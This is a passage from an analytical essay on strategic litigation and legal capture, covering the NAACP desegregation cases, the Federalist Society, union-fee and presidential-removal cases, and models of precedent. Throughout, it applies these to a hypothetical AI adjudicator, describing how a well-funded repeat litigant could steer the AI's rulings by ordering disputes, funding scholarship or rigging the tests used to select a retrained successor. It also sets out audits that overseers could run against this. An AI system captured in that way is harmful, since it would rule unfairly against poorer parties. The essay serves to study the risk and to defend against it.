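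Even the focus on education may not have been the NAACP's own choice. Francis argues that the Garland Fund steered the NAACP away from its main concern, lynching and mob violence. The Fund's 1929 proposal included $10,000 for work against lynching, the smallest item in the budget, and the 1930 plan included nothing for it. Francis quotes letters in which Walter White of the NAACP delayed, complained that he didn't know what the Fund's Morris Ernst wanted, and finally sent a draft with the remark "I have no pride of authorship".

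The letters are good evidence that White resented Ernst's control, but weaker evidence that he didn't want a campaign about schools, since he might have written them out of frustration at revising a grant application for an impatient funder. Witt also points to support for a schools campaign inside the NAACP. W.E.B. Du Bois, who edited its magazine, had already obtained money to study unequal school funding, and James Weldon Johnson argued that better schools would help Black workers to organise.

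The NAACP probably settled on a direction early and chose most of its steps in response to what its opponents had just done. For example, after Maryland offered scholarships, the next case tested them, and when Texas built a school, Marshall challenged it. A campaigner before an AI adjudicator could work in the same way, and an auditor who searched Alder's files for a master plan might find nothing. Alder would need only a goal, patience and the ability to recognise a useful dispute.

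### What the campaign needed

The NAACP had some control over which cases went forward. Murray was a good first plaintiff because nobody could dispute his qualifications, so the Maryland court had to deal with his race. A weaker applicant with his own lawyer might have gone first and lost, and the NAACP could not have prevented it. Maryland, for its part, could have avoided a precedent by quietly admitting Murray. Galanter would expect a repeat player to settle that way, but a state committed to complete exclusion could hardly settle without giving up the policy. Alder wants money, so it can settle much more easily.

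The campaign also needed lawyers, and Houston trained them. At Howard he set up the first civil rights law course at an American law school, collected files on cases from around the country and had students work on live litigation. Marshall graduated first in his class in 1933. The brief that Marshall, Hall and colleagues (1947) filed for Sipuel lists seven lawyers. Murray also became a lawyer, and in *McCready v. Byrd* (1950) he and Marshall represented an applicant to the University of Maryland's nursing school. If everyone who came before an AI adjudicator could use equally capable AI advocates, Alder would lose the kind of advantage that took Howard years to build.

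The NAACP needed judges who were open to its argument, and many were not. The state courts of Missouri, Oklahoma and Texas all ruled against it before the Supreme Court ruled for it. If a lone AI adjudicator had decided these cases and thought like the Texas trial judge, Marshall could not have taken his evidence to another court. But a campaigner could win without years of appeals if the adjudicator was open to the argument.

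Finally, politics changed. The legal scholar Derrick Bell argued in 1980 that Black Americans won in *Brown* because desegregation had come to suit white interests, especially during the Cold War. Witt replies that leaders such as Du Bois had spent decades trying to align white interests with those of Black Americans, so they were ready to use the opportunity. On either account, the briefs alone did not persuade the Court. Presidents had also replaced most of the justices since *Gaines*. Such changes might not affect an AI adjudicator with fixed goals, so a campaigner would have to rely more on the record of rulings. But a shift in public opinion could still influence the adjudicator if its designers retrained it on recent writing.

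### Correction or capture?

The NAACP's success is an argument against treating strategic litigation as a threat. The Supreme Court had misread the Constitution, and a poor group with little political power corrected the mistake through carefully chosen cases. Anyone who proposes measures to stop Alder has to explain why they would not also have stopped Marshall.

The NAACP's campaign does badly on the working test for capture when the order of disputes is changed. If its first case had been a demand in 1935 that a white primary school admit Black children, the NAACP would probably have lost, and the loss would have strengthened *Plessy*. The NAACP benefited from the actual order of cases, which it had helped to choose for that reason.

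The test distinguishes the NAACP from Alder better when it supposes that both sides have equal money. Texas appropriated $100,000 for a separate law school to keep Sweatt out of the University of Texas, more than three times what the Garland Fund gave the NAACP's entire campaign. With equal money, the NAACP would presumably have won sooner, while Alder, the richest party in its disputes, would probably lose more often.

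Even so, the order of cases mattered, so the NAACP's defence against a charge of capture has to rest on the merits, which were strong. The Amendment promises equal protection, and trial after trial had shown that separate schools were not equal. But an auditor in 1935 who relied on past rulings to interpret the Amendment would have found *Plessy* and several later decisions that allowed segregation, and would have classed the campaign as drift away from the founding rules. McReynolds reasoned much like this in his dissent, where he quoted earlier rulings that left education to the states. The test can separate the two campaigns only if the auditor can interpret the founding rules without relying on past rulings, and the parties disagree about what those rules mean.

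The overseers of an AI adjudicator have a partial solution. They could give a copy the founding rules and all the evidence, but none of the precedents, and ask it directly about the campaign's end point. If the copy agreed with the campaigner, the careful ordering had probably got round an old mistake. If it thought that a man of twenty owes nothing for an ordinary childhood education, Alder's ordering had probably produced the rule. This test is only as reliable as the copy's judgment. The Supreme Court had few precedents of its own on segregation to follow in 1896, and it still upheld segregation in *Plessy*.

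Another difference is that the NAACP eventually stated its whole aim by asking the Court to overrule *Plessy*, and the states had two hearings to defend segregation. Alder's method depends on the adjudicator never considering the full change at once. This difference is useful evidence but not proof, because Alder could also ask openly at the end, after its earlier victories had made the request seem modest.

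The litigants' poverty is a less reliable guide. If Francis is right, a foundation influenced which injustice the NAACP fought. Alder could similarly fund a case brought by a poor member of Birch to obtain a rule that would help Alder. A campaigner's interests can also differ from those of the people it represents. Du Bois came to argue that Black children needed an education, rather than either segregated or mixed schools. Witt cites estimates that desegregation displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers in the 25 years after *Brown*.

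A safeguard that stopped both campaigns would therefore do serious harm. If the Supreme Court had treated *Plessy* as beyond overruling, the NAACP could at most have won better separate schools. If the Court had taken school cases in random order, a primary school case would probably have come up early. A ban on outside funding would have left each applicant to sue alone. The University of Maryland rejected nine Black applicants in 1933 and 1934, and its policy lasted until an organisation chose a plaintiff and supplied his lawyers.

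Black Southerners also had little chance of changing the law by other means, since most could not vote. Witt writes that law "lets in the opposing sides, angels and devils alike". A safeguard that shuts out both sides favours whoever won the first rulings. If Alder had already won its four disputes when the safeguard took effect, the safeguard would protect Alder's rule from challenges by the people who had to pay.

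## The Federalist Society and the conservative legal movement

The Federalist Society is the best-known organisation in the American conservative legal movement. Its members bring cases and file briefs independently, and some of the judges who decide those cases have also belonged to it. The Society itself does not find plaintiffs, pay lawyers or file suits, unlike the NAACP, which did all three in its campaign.

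### A network that doesn't litigate

Conservative and libertarian law students at Yale and the University of Chicago founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It holds thousands of events a year, where students, professors, practising lawyers and judges try out arguments and get to know one another. The political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky told ProPublica in 2015 that it doesn't bring cases, lobby, publish position papers or endorse candidates. It claimed 40,000 to 60,000 members, and she counted four sitting Supreme Court justices among them: Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and John Roberts.

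The Society calls itself a "society of ideas". Its stated principles are that the purpose of government is to protect freedom, that the Constitution depends on dividing power between the branches of government, and that judges should say what the law is, not what it should be. Zietlow (2016), reviewing Hollis-Brusky's book *Ideas with Consequences*, puts the Society's annual budget at over $10 million and names John Olin, Richard Scaife and the Koch family among its donors.

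Staying out of court helped the Society grow. Law & Liberty's *The Most Influential Legal Organization*, which is sympathetic to the Society, credits the political scientist Steve Teles with observing that it could attract both libertarians and conservatives because it took no positions in litigation. Staying out of court also makes the Society's influence hard to trace. If Alder funded a similar debating society, a rule requiring every party to disclose who paid for its case would not reveal that funding, because the society would never pay for a case.

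### Whose ideas reached the opinions

Hollis-Brusky (2013), in *It's the Network*, examined 12 Supreme Court cases from 1983 to 2001 on federalism (the division of power between the national government and the states) and the separation of powers within the national government. She traced how Federalist Society members passed ideas to the justices through their work as litigators, academics and judges, and through amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise the court. Members were most successful at getting their ideas into opinions in the cases where the Court moved furthest from its established doctrine.

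For her later book, she listed the 1,190 people who took part in the Society's national conferences between 1982 and 2012 and checked which Supreme Court cases they had worked on. She also read conference transcripts and interviewed 36 prominent members and other legal experts. She concluded that ideas had developed inside the network for decades before the Court accepted them.

Hollis-Brusky's finding about the 12 cases could mean that new arguments persuaded the justices to go further than they otherwise would have, but it is also consistent with the justices having already made up their minds. Such justices would have borrowed most from the network when they abandoned settled doctrine, because they needed reasons that the Court's past rulings did not supply, and those are the cases where she found the most borrowing. Some of the ideas in Scalia's opinions may also have been his own to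 begin with, since he had mentored the Society's founders.

*King v. Burwell*, a 2015 challenge to health insurance subsidies, shows that arguments can make a result respectable without making a majority of justices want it. On the eve of the hearing, Hollis-Brusky said that a thirty-year campaign for reading statutes by their plain text had given the justices a "shield", which she thought was enough cover for five of them to rule against the subsidies if they wanted to. That June the Court upheld the subsidies by six votes to three, in an opinion by Roberts.

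The Law & Liberty review criticises Hollis-Brusky for slighting ideas in favour of credentials. She attributes conservatives' opposition to Harriet Miers, whom President George W. Bush nominated to the Supreme Court in 2005, to Miers's absence from Society events. The reviewer thinks they opposed Miers because she didn't meet an intellectual standard that the Society had set. On either explanation, the network helped decide who could become a judge. The reviewer also rejects Hollis-Brusky's worry that the Society polarises the law, because he thinks legal elites had long presented left-of-centre views as neutral.

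Zietlow, by contrast, doubts that members sincerely want judges only to say what the law is. They first promoted originalism (reading the Constitution by its original meaning) as a restraint on judges, and the Court later used it to overturn precedent. She also points to Hollis-Brusky's concession that constitutional change is "ultimately driven by electoral politics". Without the judges Republican presidents appointed, the network would have had far fewer willing readers on the bench.

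### Union fees, 2012 to 2018

In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court let public-employee unions charge "agency fees" to workers who had not joined. The fees could pay for bargaining on the workers' behalf but not for the union's political activity. The Court overruled *Abood* in 2018, after three cases that had left it in force.

The first was *Knox v. SEIU* (2012). California state employees, represented by lawyers from the National Right to Work Legal Defense Foundation, challenged a special charge that their union had added mid-year to fund a political campaign. The Court ruled that the union had to give non-members fresh notice and get their consent before collecting the charge from them. The ruling left ordinary agency fees in place, but Alito expressed doubts about *Abood* itself in his opinion, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that nobody had asked the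 Court to reconsider it.

In *Harris v. Quinn* (2014), the same foundation represented people in Illinois who cared for disabled patients at home. The state paid these workers, but the patients hired and supervised them. The Court voted five to four not to extend *Abood* to workers who were not full public employees. A SCOTUSblog commentator wrote that Alito's criticism of the precedent had become "much more strident", but full public employees still had to pay union fees.

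A group of California teachers then asked the Court to overrule *Abood* outright in *Friedrichs v. California Teachers Association*. To reach the Supreme Court sooner, they had asked the lower courts to rule against them quickly. The justices heard the case in January 2016, and Talking Points Memo's *Kagan* reports that *Abood* seemed likely to be overruled until Scalia died the following month. The remaining justices split four to four, which left the fees in place.

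The Governor of Illinois had meanwhile challenged the fees himself. A judge dismissed him from the case because the fees did not injure him personally, but allowed Mark Janus, a child support specialist who paid $44.58 a month, to file his own complaint. William Messenger, who had argued *Harris*, represented Janus before the Supreme Court in *Janus v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2018). With Neil Gorsuch in Scalia's seat, the Court overruled *Abood* five to four. The SCOTUSblog commentator called this "nothing more than a political decision".

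The *Janus* opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, shows how judges and litigants can guide each other. In *Harris*, the Court had questioned whether its usual test protected free speech well enough. Janus's lawyers then asked for a stricter test, and Alito described them as "picking up that cue".

The earlier cases also weakened the argument for keeping *Abood*. One reason to keep a precedent is that people have relied on it, and unions had built their contracts around agency fees. The Court gave this reliance little weight, partly because the unions had known for years that *Abood*'s status was uncertain. The Court had created much of that uncertainty itself in *Knox* and *Harris*. A ruling that leaves a precedent in force can therefore make it easier to overrule later.

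### The President's power to dismiss, 2010 to 2026

In 1926 the Supreme Court held in *Myers v. United States* that the President may dismiss executive officers at will. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it unanimously upheld a law that let the President dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress later created dozens of agencies on this model. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) the Court upheld similar protection from dismissal for a prosecutor who investigated high officials. The vote was seven to one, with Scalia dissenting. *A President Unbound* points out that William Rehnquist, a staunch conservative, wrote the opinion.

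The Supreme Court's retreat began with *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010) and ended with *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

| Case and vote | Who brought it | Protection the Court struck down | What it left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), 5–4 | An accounting firm under investigation, and a nonprofit it belonged to | For officials whose own superiors also have protection | Protection for the superiors |
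| *Seila Law* (2020), 5–4 | A law firm under investigation by a consumer agency | For the single head of an agency | Protection for members of commissions |
| *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), 7–2 on this point | Shareholders in two mortgage companies | For a single head whose agency has narrower powers | Protection for members of commissions |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), 6–3 | An FTC commissioner whom the President had dismissed | For FTC commissioners, which meant overruling *Humphrey's* | Open questions about the Federal Reserve and some specialised courts |

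The challengers in *Free Enterprise Fund* attacked a board that regulates accountants and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), without asking the Court to reconsider *Humphrey's*. The SEC could not freely dismiss the board's members, and both sides accepted that the President could not freely dismiss the SEC's commissioners. The case therefore involved two layers of protection, which the Court had never considered before. Law & Liberty's *The Mistake of Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* points out that the statute creating the SEC has no provision protecting its commissioners from dismissal. If either side had disputed the point, the Court might not have faced the new question, so a campaigner can shape a precedent by choosing what not to contest.

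The clients in these cases had little in common, but some of them shared lawyers. Michael Carvin represented the accounting firm and the nonprofit (Supreme Court docket *No. 08-861*) and later argued *King v. Burwell* and *Friedrichs*. A lawyer can therefore be a repeat player in Galanter's sense even when each client goes to court only once.

By the time *Seila Law* reached the Supreme Court, the consumer agency agreed with the law firm that its director's protection from removal was unconstitutional, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to defend it. Thomas and Gorsuch wanted to overrule *Humphrey's* in that case. Roberts, Alito and Brett Kavanaugh instead suggested that Congress could fix the problem by putting a commission in charge of the agency.

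Justice Elena Kagan had dissented in *Seila Law*, but a year later she agreed in *Collins* that the removal protection was invalid because *Seila Law* was now precedent. Ballotpedia notes that neither decision fully overruled *Humphrey's*.

In the last case, the side that wanted a new rule created the dispute. In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner from the FTC without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Slaughter sued and won in the trial court, which considered itself bound by *Humphrey's*. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had finished with it. The justices declined expedited appeals from officials Trump had dismissed from two other agencies (Good Morning America, 2025), so the Court, too, was choosing which dispute would decide the question.

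At the hearing, Roberts called *Humphrey's* "just a dried husk of whatever people used to think it was", according to ABC News' *In major blow to independent agencies, Supreme Court upholds Trump firing* (2026). His opinion of 29 June 2026 relied heavily on the earlier cases that had narrowed *Humphrey's*. He wrote that they had "all but limited it to its facts" and that following *Humphrey's* would mean departing from almost all of them.

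Sotomayor replied in dissent that each of those cases had left *Humphrey's* "firmly in place". She was right that their results were all consistent with it, but Roberts was relying on their reasoning, in which the Court had steadily rejected the precedent's premises. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* likewise describes the Court as narrowing *Humphrey's* while questioning it in nonbinding remarks. Roberts also argued that lower courts no longer knew how to apply the precedent. Sotomayor blamed the Supreme Court for this confusion, because it had recently stopped following *Humphrey's* in emergency orders.

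Gorsuch's separate opinion in effect gave litigators clear directions for future cases. He warned that the President now controlled agencies with lawmaking and judicial powers as well as executive ones, named several doctrines the Court could use to take those powers away, and urged it to "finish the journey we start today".

### The cases or the judges?

The votes on dismissal suggest that new judges mattered most. Only Scalia and John Paul Stevens voted in both *Morrison* and *Free Enterprise Fund*. Roberts, Thomas, Alito and Sotomayor voted in both *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Slaughter*. None of them changed sides. The Court voted seven to one for protection from dismissal in *Morrison* and six to three against it in *Slaughter* because presidents had replaced the justices. Trump had appointed three of the six justices in the *Slaughter* majority, as Common Dreams notes.

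The union cases come close to an experiment because the Court considered almost the same question in 2016 and 2018, with much the same arguments. Despite their careful choice of cases, the challengers were one vote short in 2016, when Scalia's seat was empty and the Court tied. The Court overruled *Abood* in 2018, after Gorsuch filled the seat.

But counting votes for each side doesn't show changes in how far a justice was willing to go. The challengers in *Harris* had asked the Court to overrule *Abood*, and a majority of five declined. Four of those five overruled it in 2018. Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh also spared commissions in 2020 and ruled against them in 2026. The intervening cases may have persuaded the justices, or given them reasons they could defend in public. They may also have been waiting for a case that raised the question directly, as Trump's dismissal of an FTC commissioner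 did.

On this evidence, appointments probably determined which way the law moved, and the sequence of cases affected the timing and the reasons the Court could give. If the accounting firm had brought its case before the justices of 1988, it would probably have lost and left *Humphrey's* stronger. The new majority could have overruled both precedents without intermediate steps, but it would have found it harder to explain why people should not have relied on them.

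Whether any of this was capture depends on the merits of the legal arguments, as it did for the NAACP. Roberts held that the Court was correcting an error from 1935. He argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to one President, and that in 1789 the first Congress recognised the President's power to dismiss officers. Sotomayor answered that the majority was imposing a theory, since the Constitution has no provision on dismissing officers, and Congress and presidents had been creating commissions whose members were protected from dismissal since 1887.

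### What Alder could copy

Alder could try to influence an AI adjudicator by choosing disputes that shift the record, supplying arguments, and changing the judge.

Supplying arguments would be the easiest of the movement's methods to copy. Alder could submit them in its own disputes, or pay scholars to write for years about what "reasonable terms" means, so that the adjudicator finds their work whenever it researches the question. This could be honest persuasion, but it becomes a problem if the adjudicator treats the amount of writing on one side as evidence for that side, or if nobody can afford to write a reply.

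An AI adjudicator doesn't retire or die, so the counterpart of appointing a judge is retraining the adjudicator or replacing it with another model. Suppose the overseers choose a successor from five candidate models by testing each on 200 practice disputes, and scholars funded by Alder wrote the disputes and the answer key. The overseers could act in good faith and still pick the candidate whose answers about training debts match Alder's position. Without bringing any disputes, Alder would then have the kind of influence over selection that the Federalist Society had when conservatives turned against Miers.

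Replacement could also work much faster than it did in the American cases. Scalia's lone dissent in *Morrison* took 38 years to become the majority's position, because justices leave one at a time. Voters also had a say through the presidents and senators they elected. Replacing a lone adjudicator changes the whole court in a day, and the three communities may have no vote on it. The overseers could rule this out by never retraining or replacing the adjudicator, but then they could not repair its faults.

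If the overseers kept old versions of the adjudicator, they would have one advantage over historians of the Supreme Court. Suppose the adjudicator once released the bookkeeper, who signed nothing, but would now make him pay. The overseers could give the old version today's record of rulings, and give the new version the record from before Alder's campaign. If the old version still releases him and the new one makes him pay with either record, the retraining probably caused the change. If both make him pay only when given today's record, the rulings did. The overseers could then repeat the test without the writings that Alder paid for. The results would be harder to interpret if the designers had trained the new version on the rulings themselves, because Alder's cases would then affect its decisions through its training as well as through the record.

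## Whether binding past rulings slow capture or preserve it

Binding precedent protects whichever rule is in force, whether it favours Alder or the leavers. It can therefore slow capture or preserve it, depending largely on which rule came first and who keeps challenging it.

### Four ways to treat a past ruling

Suppose again that the adjudicator now thinks it was too harsh on the surgeon. The dentist and the nurse signed the same agreement as the surgeon, but Alder has closed the nurse's hospital.

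| Weight of past rulings | The dentist | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| None | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Persuasive | Owes nothing if the adjudicator's doubts outweigh the evidence of the earlier ruling | The same, but with a stronger case |
| Binding, with distinguishing | Pays | May owe nothing, because the hospital closed |
| Binding without exception | Pays | Pays, because Alder trained her and she signed |

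If past rulings have no weight, Alder's victory over the engineer doesn't help it against the bookkeeper, and Alder has to win its claim for an ordinary childhood education on the merits. But a man who defeats that claim protects nobody else, and Alder can bring it against his sister a week later. A surgeon also couldn't tell what she would give up by signing an agreement.

If past rulings are persuasive rather than binding, the adjudicator treats them as evidence and may count the same evidence many times. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes models in which each court copies earlier courts whatever the facts of its own case suggest, so the later rulings add no information. Eric Talley, an economist whose work the paper covers, thought this would rarely happen, partly because judges explain their reasons in written opinions. A lone AI adjudicator could have a similar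 problem even with written opinions. Its past rulings are not independent judgments, since a flaw in its reasoning could affect them all.

### The speed of change and its direction

Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, concluded that the strength of precedent affects how fast the law changes but not where it ends up. His model has two possible accident rules, and a court can replace one with the other only when a dispute reaches trial.

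The same reasoning applies to two rules about childhood education. Under the payment rule, everyone who grew up in Alder owes a debt on leaving, while under the free rule they owe nothing. Let β be the probability that a judge who dislikes the current rule follows it anyway, and let δ be the share of judges who prefer the free rule. Alder challenges the free rule F times a decade, and leavers challenge the payment rule P times a decade.

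A challenge to the free rule succeeds only if the judge prefers the payment rule and declines to follow precedent, which has probability (1 − δ)(1 − β). A challenge to the payment rule succeeds with probability δ(1 − β). If s is the share of time for which the payment rule holds, then in the long run the changes in each direction must balance:

s × P × δ × (1 − β) = (1 − s) × F × (1 − δ) × (1 − β)

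The factor (1 − β) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

s = F(1 − δ) / [F(1 − δ) + Pδ]

Suppose the judge is impartial, so δ is one half, and Alder challenges the free rule nine times a decade while leavers challenge the payment rule three times. Then s is 9/12, so Alder's preferred rule is in force 75% of the time. This is only because Alder goes to court three times as often as leavers do.

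| | β = 0.9 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before the free rule falls | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| Average time before the payment rule falls | 67 years | 6.7 years |
| Long-run share of time under the payment rule | 75% | 75% |

With strong precedent, Alder waits about 22 years for its first success but then keeps it for about 67 years. If β is exactly 1, the first ruling is permanent.

The judge's own views can offset Alder's persistence. If the judge prefers the free rule three times out of four, the payment rule holds only half the time. If the judge always prefers the free rule, the payment rule eventually disappears, provided someone challenges it and β is below 1.

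An "impartial" judge in this model is equally likely to prefer either rule. An adjudicator with a fixed view would give the same answer to all nine of Alder's challenges. Alder gains from bringing more challenges only if the adjudicator is undecided, or if its answer varies with the arguments and facts of each dispute.

### Precedent also changes who goes to court

The cancellation in Miceli's formula holds only if F and P stay the same when β changes. In Miceli's model both change, because people are more willing to go to trial when they are more likely to win, and their chance of winning depends on precedent.

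The claimant in the model knows how much she has lost, and the defendant, who doesn't, makes one settlement offer. If losses are spread evenly between zero and M, the two sides' combined legal costs are K, and the claimant's chance of winning is w, the share of disputes that go to trial is

T = 1 − K / (w × M)

or zero if that number is negative. Alder is the claimant here. Its chance of winning is (1 − δ) + δβ under the payment rule and (1 − δ)(1 − β) under the free rule. Suppose the judge is impartial, the largest possible loss is 1,000 coins, combined legal costs are 100, and equally many disputes arise under either rule.

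| β | Alder's chance of winning under the payment rule / free rule | Disputes reaching a ruling under the payment rule / free rule | Long-run share of time under the payment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% / 25% | 87% / 60% | 41% |
| 0.9 | 95% / 5% | 89% / 0% | 0% |

Here the strength of precedent does affect the direction. When β is 0, Alder's chance of winning is the same under both rules, so both go to trial equally often. When β is 0.9, claims against the free rule are too weak to be worth bringing, so once a judge adopts that rule, it stays forever. The earlier figure of 2.2 years at β = 0 assumes that one rule is challenged nine times and the other three, but Miceli's litigants would have no reason to do this.

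Strong precedent protects leavers in this example because each claimant cares only about the present dispute. But Alder, as a repeat player, might spend 100 coins on a claim worth 50 for a small chance of changing the rule, while most leavers would not. Stronger precedent could therefore discourage leavers more than Alder, and the payment rule would last longer than Miceli's formula suggests, since the formula treats the numbers of challenges as fixed.

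### Judges who overrule one another

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, model what happens when judges disagree and can replace each other's rules. Their example is a dog that bites someone. Dogs range in aggressiveness from 0 to 1, and the owner is liable if the dog is above a threshold that the court sets. Changing the threshold takes effort, which costs the judge k. A judge overrules a precedent when

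(current threshold − preferred threshold)² ≥ 2k

Suppose equal numbers of judges prefer thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the best single threshold is 0.5.

| k | What happens to the threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | It stays wherever the first judge put it |
| 0.10 | It swings between 0.2 and 0.8, unless a judge who prefers 0.5 rules first |
| 0.04 | It keeps moving among all three values |

In their model, a threshold of 0.5 gives the wrong result in 25% of disputes, compared with 34% for each of the other two thresholds. The long-run average is 31% at every value of k. Overruling doesn't improve the law on average, because whenever a moderate judge would overrule an extreme one, the extreme judge would also overrule the moderate one. Depoorter and Rubin (2016), in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, describe a related model by Whitman, in which judges want later judges to uphold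 their rulings. If judges disagree only mildly, even those who dislike a precedent follow it, but if they disagree sharply, the law swings back and forth.

Rubin and Priest hoped that litigants would remove bad rules by challenging them more often than good ones. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that this doesn't stop the law from swinging, because litigants also consider who is on the bench. A dog owner facing a good rule will appeal if the current judges favour dog owners. When the two sides disagree enough about their chances of winning to keep litigating, the law swings as much as it would if judges could overrule freely. The law does settle on the best rule if moderate judges are readier to overrule than extreme ones and judges' views are not too far apart, but moderate judges may not be the readiest to overrule.

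Most of this danger disappears with a single adjudicator whose views never change. It has no reason to overrule a threshold that it chose and still prefers, so the law doesn't change back and forth. The power to overrule matters only if the record differs from what the adjudicator would choose afresh, for example because of the order in which Alder brought its disputes. The adjudicator can then use the power to undo Alder's gains.

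The correction would be incomplete if overruling carried a penalty. With the penalty k at 0.02, the adjudicator would leave in place any rule less than 0.20 from the one it preferred, so Alder could move a boundary from 0.50 to 0.69 and keep it there. Moving in smaller steps wouldn't take Alder any further, because the adjudicator compares the current rule with its preferred rule, not the previous one. Retraining would bring back the original problem, since successive versions with different views could overrule one another like successive judges.

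### Distinguishing adds information

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) model judges who cannot overrule a precedent but can distinguish it. In their model, the law improves on average even when judges have strong biases. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought the eccentricities of judges balance one another.

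The improvement comes from the extra fact a judge must use to distinguish a past ruling. The first judge sets a threshold for the dog's aggressiveness. The next judge keeps that threshold but also considers where the bite happened, so the owner of a gentle dog may be liable on a crowded playground and the owner of a fierce one may not be liable in an empty forest. If both judges prefer 0.5, the share of wrong results falls from 25% to 12.5%. With the same mixture of judges as before, the average share falls from 31% to 19% under the model's formulas.

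The remaining mistakes can still favour one side. In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, the second judge's bias determines who benefits from them. If that judge prefers 0.8, mistakes favouring dog owners outnumber those favouring victims sixteen to one. An auditor could therefore find that an adjudicator became more accurate during Alder's campaign, while nearly all its remaining errors favoured Alder.

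The first ruling also has a lasting effect, even if every judge is unbiased. Suppose excusing a careless owner is four times as bad as blaming a careful one. An unbiased first judge who can consider only aggressiveness sets the threshold at 0.2. An unbiased second judge then adds location to the rule, and 23% of results are wrong. If the first judge had anticipated the addition of location and chosen 0.5, only 17% would be wrong.

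A judge can also use distinguishing to remove most of a precedent's effect. *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005) gives a simpler example in which the first court makes all dog owners liable. A golden retriever then bites a man who kicked it, and a judge who sympathises with dog owners limits the precedent to unprovoked bites. This rightly excuses the retriever's owner, but it also excuses the owners of provoked pit bulls, who in the example should be liable. Once courts have used every relevant fact to draw distinctions, they cannot distinguish the case further, and the mistake is permanent.

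An adjudicator whose views never changed would still have a reason to distinguish its own rulings, since considering a new fact can make a rule more accurate. In these models, it would never overrule itself but would refine its rules whenever the gain in accuracy was worth the effort.

The model leaves out litigants' choice of which disputes to bring, which is its weak point for leavers. Unlike most leavers, Alder can respond to every defeat by bringing a dispute with a helpful new fact. Distinguishing past rulings is likely to improve the law only if both sides have competent advocates, or if the adjudicator looks for relevant facts itself.

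### A line of rulings that strengthens itself

In some legal systems, a consistent line of rulings binds later courts, but a single ruling does not. Louisiana calls this *jurisprudence constante*, and Germany has a similar idea. *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* (Fon, Parisi and Depoorter, 2005) shows how such a line can reinforce itself. If the share of successful claims of some new kind rises above a threshold, say one half, later claims become easier to win and the new right becomes established. Below the threshold, later claims become harder to win and the right shrinks.

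Suppose the adjudicator treats a rule as settled when the side favoring it wins three of the first five disputes. If each side has an even chance in every dispute, Alder has a 50% chance of establishing its rule. If Alder chooses disputes in which it has a 70% chance of winning, this rises to 84%. Requiring four wins out of five reduces it to 53% but leaves the question unsettled more often.

People who care only about their own disputes can damage their own side. A claimant in the model sues when

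p × W − (1 − p) × L − C > 0

where p is the chance of winning, W the gain from winning, L the loss from losing and C the legal cost. Suppose a leaver who pleads hardship would gain 900 coins by winning and lose 100 by losing, with legal costs of 100. It is worth going ahead with any chance above 20%. If the first ten leavers each have a 30% chance, about seven lose, and the adjudicator comes to regard hardship as a poor excuse. A later leaver with a much better case then suffers for their defeats. Fon and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which a claimant with a strong case stays out of court because the costs are too high, so later claimants miss a helpful precedent. A campaigner such as Alder can avoid both mistakes.

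Precedent may also grow stronger as rulings accumulate. *When Common Law Ages* (2024) finds a growing reliance on precedent across two centuries of American judicial opinions. It attributes this partly to political polarisation among judges and partly to the volume of case law, which has grown much faster than the population. At the reported exponent of 1.7, case law roughly triples when the population doubles.

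If precedent strengthens over time, β no longer cancels, and winning early becomes much more valuable. Suppose β is 0.5 in the adjudicator's first years and 0.95 later. With nine challenges a decade, Alder needs an average of 4.4 years to defeat the free rule in the early period. Once β has risen, leavers who bring three challenges a decade need about 133 years to defeat the payment rule. An AI adjudicator could probably read a long record more easily than human judges, so a growing number of rulings might not strengthen precedent by itself, but the designers could strengthen it by telling the adjudicator to give more weight to well-established rules.

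### Why a learning court should contradict itself

The judges in most of these models know what they want. *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti 2010) models a single permanent court with unchanging aims that doesn't know where the right boundary lies. Such a court is closer to an AI adjudicator with fixed goals.

Suppose claims against leavers again range from 0 (strongest) to 1 (weakest). After full investigations, the adjudicator has granted a claim at 0.2 and refused one at 0.8, so the correct boundary is somewhere between them. A full investigation imposes a burden C, and a wrong ruling does harm L. To save effort, the adjudicator extends each precedent some distance into the uncertain range and investigates only the claims in the middle. If it ignores the future, it extends each precedent by a fraction C/L of that range. If C is one third of L, it grants claims up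 to 0.4, refuses those above 0.6, and investigates only those in between.

The adjudicator first receives a claim at 0.62 and refuses it without investigating. It then investigates a claim at 0.58 and grants it. It now knows that the boundary is between 0.58 and 0.8, so it grants claims up to about 0.65. If another claim arises at 0.62, the adjudicator grants it, although it refused an identical one earlier. Baker and Mezzetti prove that a rational court will sometimes treat like cases differently in this way, unless it has stopped investigating altogether.

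Binding the adjudicator to its refusal at 0.62 would commit it to a guess. The models suggest a narrower rule, under which only fully investigated rulings bind. Baker and Mezzetti assume that full investigations are always right, so in their model this rule never makes a wrong ruling binding. For a real adjudicator, the binding rulings would be only as reliable as the investigations behind them.

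Their court also eventually stops learning if C is more than half of L. For example, if C is 60% of L and the court values the next period 90% as much as the present one, it stops when the uncertain range is narrower than about 0.09. It then draws a line through the middle of that range and accepts the remaining mistakes. A lower C lets it keep learning, and if C is at most half of L, it eventually finds the right boundary.

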